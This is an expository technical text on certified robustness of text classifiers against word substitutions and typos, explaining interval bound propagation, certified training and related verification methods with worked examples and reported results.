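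$$\mu=\sum_j a_j\,\frac{\underline x_j+\overline x_j}{2}+b,\qquad r=\sum_j|a_j|\,\frac{\overline x_j-\underline x_j}{2},$$

$$\underline z=\mu-r,\qquad \overline z=\mu+r.$$

The rule is safe because it sets each term $a_jx_j$ to its extreme, so no inputs within their intervals can push the sum further. For a whole layer, this form takes two matrix multiplications, while working directly with the lower and upper limits would take four.

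Linear layers alternate with *activation functions*, which act on one number at a time. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, while the sigmoid and tanh functions squeeze any number into a fixed range. All three are monotonic, which means that the output never falls when the input rises. The lowest output therefore comes from the lowest input and the highest from the highest:

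$$\underline z=\sigma(\underline x),\qquad \overline z=\sigma(\overline x).$$

ReLU, for example, turns the interval $[-1,3]$ into $[0,3]$.

Gowal and colleagues had already given these two rules, which are enough for convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues derived two more for components common in language processing. The first is for products of two activations. A *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), which processes a text one word at a time and updates an internal state, multiplies activations by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes on. *Attention*, a mechanism that weighs words against one another, uses dot products, which are sums of products. The linear rule does not cover these products because it assumes fixed weights, and here both factors vary.

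For $z=x_1x_2$, the limits are the lowest and highest of four products:

$$\underline z=\min C,\qquad \overline z=\max C,\qquad C=\{\underline x_1\underline x_2,\ \underline x_1\overline x_2,\ \overline x_1\underline x_2,\ \overline x_1\overline x_2\}.$$

If one factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its extremes occur at that other factor's limits. This holds for either factor, so the four products of the factors' limits always include the extremes. If $x_1$ lies in $[-1,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[3,4]$, these products are $-3$, $-4$, $6$ and $8$, and the interval for $x_1x_2$ is $[-4,8]$.

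The other new rule is for the *softmax*, which turns a list of scores $z_1,\dots,z_m$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as the weights that attention gives to words. The number at position $c$ is

$$p_c=\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^m\exp(z_j)}.$$

It rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. It is therefore highest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits, and lowest in the opposite case:

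$$\overline p_c=\frac{\exp(\overline z_c)}{\exp(\overline z_c)+\sum_{j\ne c}\exp(\underline z_j)},\qquad
\underline p_c=\frac{\exp(\underline z_c)}{\exp(\underline z_c)+\sum_{j\ne c}\exp(\overline z_j)}.$$

If the first of two scores lies in $[1,2]$ and the second in $[0,1]$, the first softmax value lies between 0.5 and about 0.88.

The exponentials of large scores can exceed the largest number a computer can store, so Jia and colleagues calculate the logarithm of the softmax. The sum used for the upper limit differs for each position, because only that position's score is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits. To avoid recomputing the sum each time, they add up all the $\exp(\underline z_j)$ once and then, for each position $c$, add $\exp(\overline z_c)-\exp(\underline z_c)$ to that total.

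### From the scores to the loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per label, known as a *logit*, and the classifier picks the label with the highest one. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, is highest when the true label $y$ has its lowest possible logit and all the other labels have their highest, so its upper bound is

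$$\overline{\ell}=-\ln\frac{\exp(\underline z_y)}{\exp(\underline z_y)+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp(\overline z_j)}.$$

When there are only two labels, a single score $s$ is enough, with a positive score meaning the positive label. The loss on a positive text is then $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which falls as $s$ rises, so the lower limit of the score gives the upper bound on the loss:

$$\overline{\ell}=\ln(1+e^{-\underline s}).$$

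The text is certified if $\underline s>0$, or with more labels, if $\underline z_y$ is higher than $\overline z_j$ for every other label $j$.

Gowal and colleagues tighten this last comparison by merging the subtraction of the logits with the final linear layer. Suppose that this layer calculates two logits from one activation $h$, with $z_1=h+1$ and $z_2=h$, and that $h$ lies anywhere in $[0,10]$. Bounded separately, the first logit lies in $[1,11]$ and the second in $[0,10]$. These intervals overlap, so comparing them gives no certificate, although $z_1$ is always exactly 1 higher than $z_2$. With the merged layer, $h$ cancels out of $z_1-z_2$ before the interval is calculated, and the difference is 1.

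The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for each limit. For a convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained on the bound, certificates for 1,000 film reviews took 5 seconds to compute, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### A worked example

Take the favourable review "great film", and let the attacker replace "great" with "good" and "film" with "movie". The word vectors have two coordinates:

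- "great" is $(2,1)$ and "good" is $(1,0)$
- "film" is $(0,1)$ and "movie" is $(0,0)$

The classifier adds the two vectors to get $(a,b)$ and calculates the score

$$s=a-0.5b-0.25,$$

where a positive score means a favourable review. With only four versions, one can check all of them.

| Text | $a$ | $b$ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great film | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.387 |
| great movie | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.252 |
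| good film | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| good movie | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.387 |

Every score is positive, so the classifier is robust on this review. The worst-case loss is 0.576, from "good film".

IBP reaches a different answer. The box for the first word runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. For the second word, the first coordinate is always 0 and the second runs from 0 to 1. Adding the limits puts $a$ in $[1,2]$ and $b$ in $[0,2]$. Since $a$ has a positive weight and $b$ a negative one, the lowest score combines the lowest $a$ with the highest $b$:

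$$\underline s=1-0.5\times2-0.25=-0.25.$$

The bound on the loss is therefore $\ln(1+e^{0.25})\approx0.826$. With two labels, the classifier is guaranteed to be right only if the loss is below $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The true worst-case loss is below that threshold, but the bound is above it, so the review is not certified.

The cause is the corner of the box where $a=1$ and $b=2$. No input reaches it, because $a=1$ requires "good" and $b=2$ requires "great" and "film". The bound in effect combines the first coordinate of "good" with the second coordinate of "great" to give the vector $(1,1)$, which belongs to neither word.

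### Transforming each word before taking intervals

The error disappears if the linear map $x-0.5y$ comes before the intervals. Applied to each word separately, it turns "great" into 1.5, "good" into 1, "film" into $-0.5$ and "movie" into 0. The first word now contributes between 1 and 1.5 and the second between $-0.5$ and 0. Adding the lower limits and the constant gives

$$\underline s=1-0.5-0.25=0.25,$$

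which is exactly the lowest real score. The loss bound falls to 0.576, and the review is certified.

The result is exact because the score is now a sum of one number per word. The attacker chooses each word independently, so the lowest total uses the lowest number at each position, which corresponds to a real text, "good film". If we applied the same map after drawing the boxes, the box for "great" and "good" would give a contribution between 0.5 and 2 instead of between 1 and 1.5, and the lower limit on the score would again be $-0.25$.

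Jia and colleagues build this order of steps into their networks. They start from a fixed, ready-made vector $\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)$ for each word and pass it through a small layer of its own:

$$\phi(w)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(G\,\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)+c\big).$$

Training sets the weights $G$ and the constants $c$. The network applies this layer to the original word and to each substitute before taking the minimum and maximum of each coordinate. The ReLU would turn the $-0.5$ for "film" into 0, but the layer can have a second output with the opposite sign, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5y-x)$, which gives 0.5 for "film" and 0 for the other three words. Subtracting the second output from the first again gives a lower limit of exactly 0.25.

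In the example, the linear map is the entire classifier, so no later layer can loosen the intervals. A real network has further layers that combine several words, and the intervals can loosen again there. Delaying the intervals is possible only while the network processes each word separately, because once a layer mixes words, the number of combinations to try multiplies. Huang and colleagues also delay the intervals by one step. They pass the corner points of their simplex through the network's first layer one at a time, then take the lowest and highest value of each activation.

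A second benefit of the learned layer is that training can adjust the coordinates. A box fits a set of vectors loosely if they lie along a diagonal, as "great" and "good" do, and much more tightly if they differ in only one coordinate. When Jia and colleagues train on the upper bound, wide boxes raise the loss, which pushes the layer to rearrange the vectors so that substitutes fit into tight boxes.

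To measure the effect, they calculated the average width of each word's box, dividing each coordinate by its spread over the vocabulary so that shrinking all the vectors would not count as an improvement. In a convolutional network trained on the bound, the boxes were narrower than those around the original vectors for 78.2% of the words that had substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training, so most of the improvement came from training on the bound.

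Jia and colleagues tested the effects of the learned layer and the order of the steps separately. In one comparison, they removed the layer and used the original vectors directly. In the other, they kept the layer but drew the boxes around the original vectors before applying it. They could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy in either case on a development set of film reviews, compared with about 72.5% for their normal design. A classifier that always answered "positive" would be certified on about half of the reviews, so the guarantee was almost worthless in both cases.

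In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) optimised the word vectors directly, training them to reduce the largest distance between a word and its synonyms in each coordinate. Because chains of synonyms link "good" to "bad", the training also pushes each word away from randomly chosen others until they are a set distance apart. Combined with training on the bound, these vectors raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%. With one round of ordinary training instead of training on the bound, certified accuracy was still 72.37%, so well-arranged word vectors alone provide much of the benefit.

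### How intervals widen inside a network

Each of the four rules gives the tightest possible limits for a single output if the inputs can vary independently within their intervals. The limits become loose when the inputs depend on each other, as they usually do. In the worked example, the two coordinates of a word vector are linked because they come from the same word, but a box discards that link.

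The empty space in a box grows with the number of coordinates, so the bounds must also hold for more combinations that no real input can produce. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this weakness *geometric loss*. They give the example of a ball in $n$ dimensions. The corners of the smallest box around it are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, which is 1.4 times as far in two dimensions and about 17 times in 300. The box around the vectors of nine interchangeable words also has corners far from every word, although the vectors do not form a ball.

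The same thing happens between activations further inside the network. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, illustrate it with two quantities,

$$A=1+x+2y,\qquad B=1-x-2y+z,$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ each lie between $-1$ and 1. In the sum $A+B$, both $x$ and $y$ cancel, leaving $2+z$, which lies in $[1,3]$. Interval arithmetic first puts $A$ in $[-2,4]$ and $B$ in $[-3,5]$, and then adds the limits to get $[-5,9]$, an interval seven times as wide. Once $A$ and $B$ are separate intervals, no record remains that a high $x$ raises one and lowers the other.

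The softmax rule has this defect too. In the earlier example, the first value could be as high as 0.88 and the second as high as 0.5. Both limits are correct, but the two values always add up to 1, so they cannot both reach their maximums. The bounds for a later layer that uses both values must still allow for a total of 1.38.

These errors accumulate with depth, because each layer's limits are calculated from those of the layer before. For example, if a square with sides parallel to the axes is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. Rotating both back by 45 degrees returns the square to its original position, but the box is now tilted, and the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is twice as wide as the square. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026)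 describes the same growth in error in networks that stand in for other calculations.

Krukowski and colleagues call this the *wrapping effect*, a term from the study of differential equations. They prove that, for layers that only rotate their inputs in random directions, each layer multiplies the width of the intervals by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}},$$

where $n$ is the number of activations per layer. For 100 activations, the factor is about 8. After five layers, the intervals are therefore about 32,000 times as wide as at the start, whereas the smallest box around the true outputs is only about 8 times as wide.

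Trained networks do not consist of random rotations, so this result may not hold for a particular classifier. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the layer-by-layer boxes with the smallest boxes around the true outputs and finds that training on the interval bound brings the two closer. It also shows that layers that compress many activations into few are inherently imprecise, so a network needs wide layers for tight bounds.

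An LSTM is hard to bound tightly because its chain of calculations grows with the text. At every word, it multiplies its state by gates that depend on the previous state, but the product rule treats a gate and the state as independent, which makes the interval too wide. The next update starts from that interval, and a 200-word review has 200 updates. The convolutional network that Jia and colleagues used has a short chain for reviews of any length, because each convolution covers three neighbouring words and the network then averages the results.

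Jia and colleagues suggest that this amplification is one reason their LSTM did worse than their other networks on film reviews, with 63.0% certified accuracy against 74.2% for the convolutional network. The LSTM's accuracy under attack was also low, at 64.7%, so a loose bound at test time can explain at most 1.7 points of the difference. Long chains of updates may have done more damage during training, since a network that must keep its intervals narrow over hundreds of updates has less freedom to fit the reviews.

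Long chains do not always make certification impossible. Jia and colleagues separately trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The network had to retain the first word through all the updates, whatever the middle words were. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but the training sequences had at most ten words, far fewer than a film review.

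### Why the errors go in one direction

A loose bound can only make a classifier look less robust than it is. Suppose that a text is vulnerable, so some permitted version has a score of zero or below. IBP's final interval, however wide it is, contains the score of every permitted version, including this one. Its lower limit must therefore also be zero or below, and the text gets no certificate.

The worked example makes this concrete if its constant, $-0.25$, becomes a variable $k$. The lowest real score is $0.5+k$, and the lower limit from the boxes is $k$. There are three cases:

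- If $k$ is above 0, the review is robust and IBP certifies it.
- If $k$ is above $-0.5$ but no higher than 0, the review is robust, but IBP does not certify it.
- If $k$ is $-0.5$ or below, "good film" does not get a positive score, and IBP does not certify the review.

Applying the linear map to each word first gives a lower limit of $0.5+k$, which removes the second case. Neither calculation certifies a vulnerable review for any value of $k$, but a missing certificate does not show whether the second or third case applies.

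This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. If a lower limit is barely above zero, a rounding error could in principle put it on the wrong side of zero. Krukowski and colleagues therefore used software that tracks rounding errors and includes them in the limits. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this for neural networks.

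## Training on the bound and what it guaranteed

IBP rarely certifies a network trained only in the ordinary way. When Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network this way on film reviews, they could certify one review in 1,000. To get useful certificates, they included the bound in the training loss, an approach known as *certified training*.

### The objective and the schedule

For a training text $x$ with label $y$, let $\ell(x,y)$ be the ordinary loss and $\overline\ell(x,y)$ the upper bound that IBP computes. Training looks for network weights that minimise

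$$\sum_{(x,y)}(1-\kappa)\,\ell(x,y)+\kappa\,\overline\ell(x,y),$$

where $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the bound. For the review "great film" in the earlier example, the ordinary loss was 0.387 and the bound from the boxes was 0.826. With $\kappa=0.8$, this review would contribute $0.2\times0.387+0.8\times0.826\approx0.738$ to the total. The bound comes from the same kinds of operation as the network's ordinary output, so the usual training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects it.

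Gowal and colleagues had used an objective of this form for images and found that training was unstable if the intervals had their full width from the start. Jia's team therefore widened them gradually. They shrank each word's box towards the vector of the original word by a factor $\epsilon$:

$$\underline z_{ij}\leftarrow\phi(x_i)_j-\epsilon\,\big(\phi(x_i)_j-\underline z_{ij}\big),\qquad
\overline z_{ij}\leftarrow\phi(x_i)_j+\epsilon\,\big(\overline z_{ij}-\phi(x_i)_j\big).$$

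At $\epsilon=0$ the box is a single point and the bound equals the ordinary loss. At $\epsilon=1$ the box has its full size. For "great film", the bound rises from 0.387 at $\epsilon=0$ to 0.576 at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 0.826 at $\epsilon=1$. Bounds at intermediate $\epsilon$ are not guarantees, because a shrunken box leaves out the real substitutes.

In the main experiments, the team raised $\epsilon$ steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 to 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Over the same period, they raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.8 for film reviews and to 0.5 for sentence pairs. They then continued training at these values and used certified accuracy on a separate development set to decide when to stop.

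### Why training tightens the bound

The bound is the true worst-case loss plus the excess from loose intervals. Training on the bound can lower it by making the network more robust or by tightening the intervals. Ordinary training does not optimise for tight intervals.

Suppose a network copies an input $x$ into two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and calculates the score $s=3h_1-2h_2$. The score always equals $x$, so it lies in $[-1,1]$ whenever $x$ does. IBP treats the two activations as independent and puts $s$ in $[-5,5]$. A second network that calculates $s=h_1$ gives the same score as the first for every input, but its IBP interval is exactly $[-1,1]$. Both networks have the same ordinary loss, but certified training favours the second because its worst-case bound is smaller.

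*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures this effect with *tightness*, the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. Tightness is 0.2 for the first network in the example and 1 for the second. The paper proves, under some assumptions, that in networks made only of linear layers a small training step cannot lower tightness if it lowers the extra loss from the intervals. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on attacked images had a tightness of 0.001, while the same design trained on the interval bound reached 0.803.

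Tight intervals restrict what a network can compute. In the example, the looseness came from two contributions of opposite sign, $3x$ and $-2x$, that partly cancelled. In a network of two linear layers with weights $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$, IBP is exact only if no such cancellation occurs:

$$\Big|\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big|=\sum_k\big|W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\big|\quad\text{for every input } j \text{ and output } i.$$

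If no weight is zero, this condition links the effects of different inputs. When two inputs both raise one output, and the first also raises another, the second must too. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 such effects, but training can set the signs of only 19 freely. Networks with ReLUs are harder to analyse, but this restriction probably explains part of the loss of accuracy from certified training.

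### The tasks, the attack and the baselines

Jia's team tested certified training on the IMDB film reviews and on the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset. Each SNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the hypothesis.

The simplest network for each task was a *bag-of-words* model, which averages or sums the word vectors, ignoring their order, and passes the result through a few more layers. For reviews, the team also trained a convolutional network and an LSTM. For sentence pairs, the other design was a *decomposable attention* model, which compares the words of one sentence with those of the other.

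Each word had up to eight substitutes. They came from the synonym space described earlier, which uses *counter-fitted* vectors, and had to lie within a maximum distance of the original word. The language model compared the text with and without each substitute, using about six words on either side, and rejected any that lowered the text's log probability by more than 5. If the logarithm is natural, an accepted substitute could make the text up to about 150 times less likely.

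The language model filtered substitutes only at test time. During training, the boxes covered all the neighbours so that the network would not depend on a particular filter. Certified training therefore had to protect against more substitutions than the test allowed, which may have reduced accuracy on clean text.

The counter-fitted vectors cover 50,000 words, and the attacker had no substitutes for any other word. In the IMDB experiments, Jia and colleagues deleted all other words from the reviews, because a network could have obtained certificates by basing its decisions on them without being robust in any general sense. Nearly half of the remaining vocabulary had no substitutes either, so the networks could still obtain certificates by relying on words the attacker could not change.

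The two baselines were ordinary training and *data augmentation*, which added four randomly altered versions of each text to the training data and then minimised the ordinary loss. The team did not test adversarial training, because searching for an attack at every training step would have been too slow. The attack at test time was the genetic search, which ran for 40 rounds.

### Results

The table gives attack accuracy and certified accuracy for each type of training. The IMDB figures come from 1,000 test reviews and the SNLI figures from all 9,824 test pairs.

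| Task and network | Ordinary, attacked (%) | Ordinary, certified (%) | Augmented, attacked (%) | Augmented, certified (%) | Bound, attacked (%) | Bound, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 2.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
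| SNLI, attention | 40.3 | 1.4 | 70.8 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

(In the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the conference papers, the abstract for Jia and colleagues gives 12% and 41% for ordinary training and augmentation on IMDB. The abstract and tables of the paper that Jia and colleagues published in the proceedings give the lower figures used here.)

On film reviews, accuracy under attack was more than twice as high with certified training as the best result with augmentation. For all three networks trained this way, certified accuracy was within two points of accuracy under attack, which leaves little uncertainty about their true robust accuracy.

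Training on the bound had a much smaller advantage over augmentation on sentence pairs, at three points for the attention model and 6.5 for the bag of words. The hypotheses in SNLI are short and have far fewer permitted versions than a film review of several hundred words, so a few random samples cover them better. But although the attention model trained with augmentation withstood the genetic attack on 70.8% of the pairs, its robustness could be proved for only 1.4%.

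On IMDB, raising the number of altered copies per review from 1 to 64 improved accuracy under attack somewhat, but it stayed far below that of certified training. Even 64 copies are a tiny fraction of a typical review's permitted versions.

### Which texts remained vulnerable

The team also examined development-set reviews that a convolutional network labelled correctly until the genetic attack altered them. After certified training, the network had usually been unsure about these reviews before the attack. It had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% after ordinary training and 87% after augmentation. High confidence was therefore a much better sign of robustness after certified training.

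The two networks also differed in how many words the attack had to change. Against the ordinary network, attacks changed between one and 15 words, for example turning "very cheesy" into "supremely dorky". Against the network trained on the bound, the attack either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed. Certified training had nearly eliminated errors that need many small changes in combination, the kind of error that random samples are least likely to cover.

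### The cost of training and the effect of the schedule

An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one, but the certificates were quick to compute afterwards.

Jia and colleagues tested the schedule by holding $\epsilon$ at 1, or $\kappa$ at its final value, throughout training. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews.

| Network | Both rise (%) | Only $\epsilon$ rises (%) | Only $\kappa$ rises (%) | Both fixed (%) |
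|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8 | 69.8 | 46.6 | 66.3 |
| Convolutional | 72.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| LSTM | 62.5 | 63.0 | 43.7 | 62.0 |

Widening the boxes gradually helped every network, but how much depended on $\kappa$. Using full-width boxes from the start reduced the certified accuracy of the bag of words and the LSTM below that of a classifier that always gives the same answer when $\kappa$ rose, but lowered the LSTM's by only one point when $\kappa$ was constant. This may be because a low $\kappa$ at the start lets the network settle on weights with very loose intervals, which are hard to correct once the full bound starts to affect training.

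Keeping $\kappa$ constant gave certified accuracy 0.5 to 2 points higher than raising it gradually, although with 1,000 reviews, differences this small could be due to chance. The best schedule depends on the task. The LSTM that had to compare the first and last words of a sequence got stuck in a poor solution unless the team gave it 50 epochs of ordinary training before introducing the bound.

### The loss of clean accuracy

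The convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered film reviews was 89% after ordinary training and 81% after certified training. The bag-of-words model's accuracy on sentence pairs dropped from 83% to 79%.

Whether training on the bound is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If all errors are equally bad and attackers use the genetic search, the network trained on the bound makes fewer errors overall on film reviews when attackers alter more than about 11% of the texts. For the bag-of-words model on sentence pairs, the threshold is about 10%. If attacks are rarer, the ordinarily trained model is more accurate on average, but an attacker can usually get a particular text misclassified.

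The lost accuracy came from *underfitting*, in which a network fails to learn even its training examples well. The network trained on the bound labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network managed on reviews it had never seen. The problem persisted when the team made the network deeper or wider. They suggested that the permitted substitutions might act as noise, but noted that a large enough network should still be able to fit the training data. Better optimisation or tighter bounds might therefore help.

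The restriction on cancelling contributions offers a more specific explanation, and experiments on images support it. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, adding layers improved the fit to the training images up to a depth of seven, then made it worse. Extra width always helped, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 55.85% to 56.18%, so it is unsurprising that a larger network did not solve the problem for film reviews.

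The same paper gives evidence that training on the full bound can restrict a network more than robustness requires. It compared plain IBP training with SABR, a method that calculates intervals for only a small part of the permitted region, around a point that an attack has found. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 2/255 of its range, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Tightness | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
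|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |

SABR was better on both measures despite much looser intervals, but its certificates came from a more precise verifier that needed much more computation. When the attacker could make changes four times as large, SABR needed almost the same tightness as IBP, and its advantage in certified accuracy shrank to 0.2 points.

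Some of the loss on film reviews may also come from the substitutes. In the attacks that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest" and "bad" becomes "wicked". "Wicked" can be praise, and "toughest" is barely a criticism of a film. A classifier that must give the same answer for both words in each pair has to ignore some evidence of the writer's opinion, however tight its bounds are.

### Comparing clean and certified accuracy

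The 81% and 74.2% for the convolutional network come from one choice of settings. Jia's team varied the final $\kappa$ between 0.01 and 1 and found that certified training could trade clean accuracy for robustness to varying degrees. If another method reached 84% clean and 72% certified accuracy, the two pairs of figures alone would not show which method was better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, synonym encoding kept more clean accuracy than interval training, but a smaller weight on the bound would probably have narrowed the difference.

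Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, propose comparing methods by their *Pareto fronts*. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings for which no other setting improves one measure without worsening the other. To find these fronts for image classifiers, they ran an automated search of 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. The search tuned all the settings together, including the learning rate, the schedule length and the weight on the bound.

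The search showed that earlier studies had often tuned the older methods poorly. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, a published version of plain IBP training had 66.84% clean and 52.85% certified accuracy, while the search found settings that reached 71.40% and 55.54%. With changes of up to 8/255, the differences between all the methods were small, and plain IBP was among the best for anyone who preferred higher clean accuracy. Part of the apparent progress since 2018 therefore came from better tuning of the newer methods.

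For plain IBP, Kaulen and colleagues found that giving more weight to the ordinary loss for longer produced better combinations of clean and certified accuracy. The finding on film reviews that a constant $\kappa$ worked at least as well may not conflict with this, because that comparison measured only certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had introduced the gradual change in weight partly to preserve clean accuracy, and that benefit would not have appeared in the film-review table.

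Researchers who train on interval bounds for images also commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test set, which favours settings that happen to suit those particular images. Kaulen's team did the same in their main comparison to keep their figures comparable with earlier work. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the fronts were almost always worse. They conclude that earlier results were substantially inflated, although the smaller training set may account for some of the difference.

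The film-review results do not have this fault, because Jia and colleagues chose their settings on development reviews of different films from those in the training set and used the test reviews only for the final figures. The certified accuracy of 74.2%, measured on 1,000 reviews, has a sampling error of about 1.4 points either way. Kaulen's team also warn that their findings may not apply to attacks other than small changes to every pixel, so it is still unknown how much certified training for word substitutions would gain from better tuning.

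## Tighter bounds, larger models and other edits

Jia and colleagues certified networks against an attacker who can replace every word of a text at once. At the same conference in 2019, Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to at most a fixed number $\delta$ of edits, each either a synonym from a paraphrase database or a keyboard typo. If each position had its own box, a certificate against three typos would also have to cover texts with a typo in every character.

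### A simplex around the sentence

A *simplex* is the counterpart of a triangle in any number of dimensions. It consists of a set of corner points and all their weighted averages. Huang and colleagues start by joining the vectors of a text's symbols, which may be words or characters, into one long vector $x_0$. They do the same for every text that is one edit away, which gives the vectors $p_1,\dots,p_M$. For a single edit, these vectors and $x_0$ are the corners of the simplex. For up to $\delta$ edits, $x_0$ stays where it is and every other corner moves $\delta$ times as far away from it:

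$$z_m=x_0+\delta\,(p_m-x_0).$$

The stretched simplex contains every text that the attacker can produce. Take $\delta=2$ and two edits at different positions, $p_1$ and $p_2$. They change separate parts of the long vector, so their effects add up, and the text with both edits is

$$x_0+(p_1-x_0)+(p_2-x_0)=\tfrac12 z_1+\tfrac12 z_2.$$

This point lies halfway between two corners. In general, a text with $\delta$ edits is the average of $\delta$ corners. If the attacker makes fewer edits, the remaining terms in the average are $x_0$.

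How much this helps depends on $\delta$. Suppose an activation in the first layer adds up one number for each of 20 words. Replacing one word can lower the sum by 0.5, another by 0.3, and each of the remaining 18 by 0.1. With two replacements, the largest real drop is 0.8. The simplex allows a drop of 1.0, because one of its corners counts the most damaging edit twice, and the boxes allow 2.6. But the simplex bound grows by 0.5 with every permitted edit, so it is looser than the boxes from six edits on, and boxes are the better choice when an attacker may change every word.

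There are few corners because only single edits are counted, so running the first layer on each one takes little compute. In SST, a collection of short film reviews, a review has at most 206 versions with one typo, but up to 1,436,026 with as many as three.

Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on SST and AG's News. The attacker could make up to three edits in a review or two in a news item, which is few enough to test every permitted version. The table compares accuracy under the HotFlip attack with the exact robust accuracy from this exhaustive search.

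| Training | SST typos, HotFlip (%) | SST typos, exact (%) | SST synonyms, HotFlip (%) | SST synonyms, exact (%) | AG's News typos, HotFlip (%) | AG's News typos, exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5 | 10.3 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random edits added | 37.8 | 13.7 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 74.9 | 25.8 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| On the bound | 73.1 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

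Adversarial training looked slightly better than training on the bound against typos in reviews when HotFlip was the only test. The exhaustive search found a harmful combination for about two thirds of the reviews that had withstood HotFlip. One typo that HotFlip missed changed "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times" and flipped the predicted label. Synonyms produce far fewer versions to search, at most 5,136 per review, and with them adversarial training came within two points of training on the bound.

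Training on the bound lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points for typos in reviews, 3.1 for synonyms and 1.9 for news. IBP gives a proof, and Huang and colleagues describe the share it certified for the network trained against typos in reviews as comparable to the exhaustive figure. The bound was very loose for networks trained in other ways. Word vectors that put synonyms close together shrink the simplex, which raised the share of reviews that IBP could certify by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain after ordinary training.

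### Edits that change the length of a text

Keyboard slips and synonym swaps leave the number of symbols unchanged. IBP depends on this because it assigns an interval to each position. If an attacker inserts one character at the start of a text, every later character shifts by one place, and the intervals no longer match the symbols.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, which limits how much a convolutional classifier's output can change with each character edit, without using intervals. The *Levenshtein distance* $d(S,S')$ between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. For example, "cat" and "carts" are two edits apart. According to the paper's survey, earlier deterministic methods covered only replacements and a few special cases,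 such as removing function words or duplicating a word.

Let $g(S)$ be the *margin*, the score of the true label minus the score of a wrong one. A number $G$ is a *Lipschitz constant* for the margin if

$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\,d(S,S')\quad\text{for all texts } S'.$$

After $k$ edits, the margin is therefore at least $g(S)-Gk$. This stays positive as long as $k$ is smaller than $g(S)/G$, so the *certified radius*, the number of edits that the classifier provably withstands, is

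$$k^*=\left\lfloor\frac{g(S)}{G}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the margin is 2.6 and $G$ is 1. One edit leaves a margin of at least 1.6 and two edits leave at least 0.6, but three could bring it down to −0.4. The radius is 2. If $G$ were 4, even one edit could flip the label, and the radius would be 0. With several wrong labels, the smallest radius counts.

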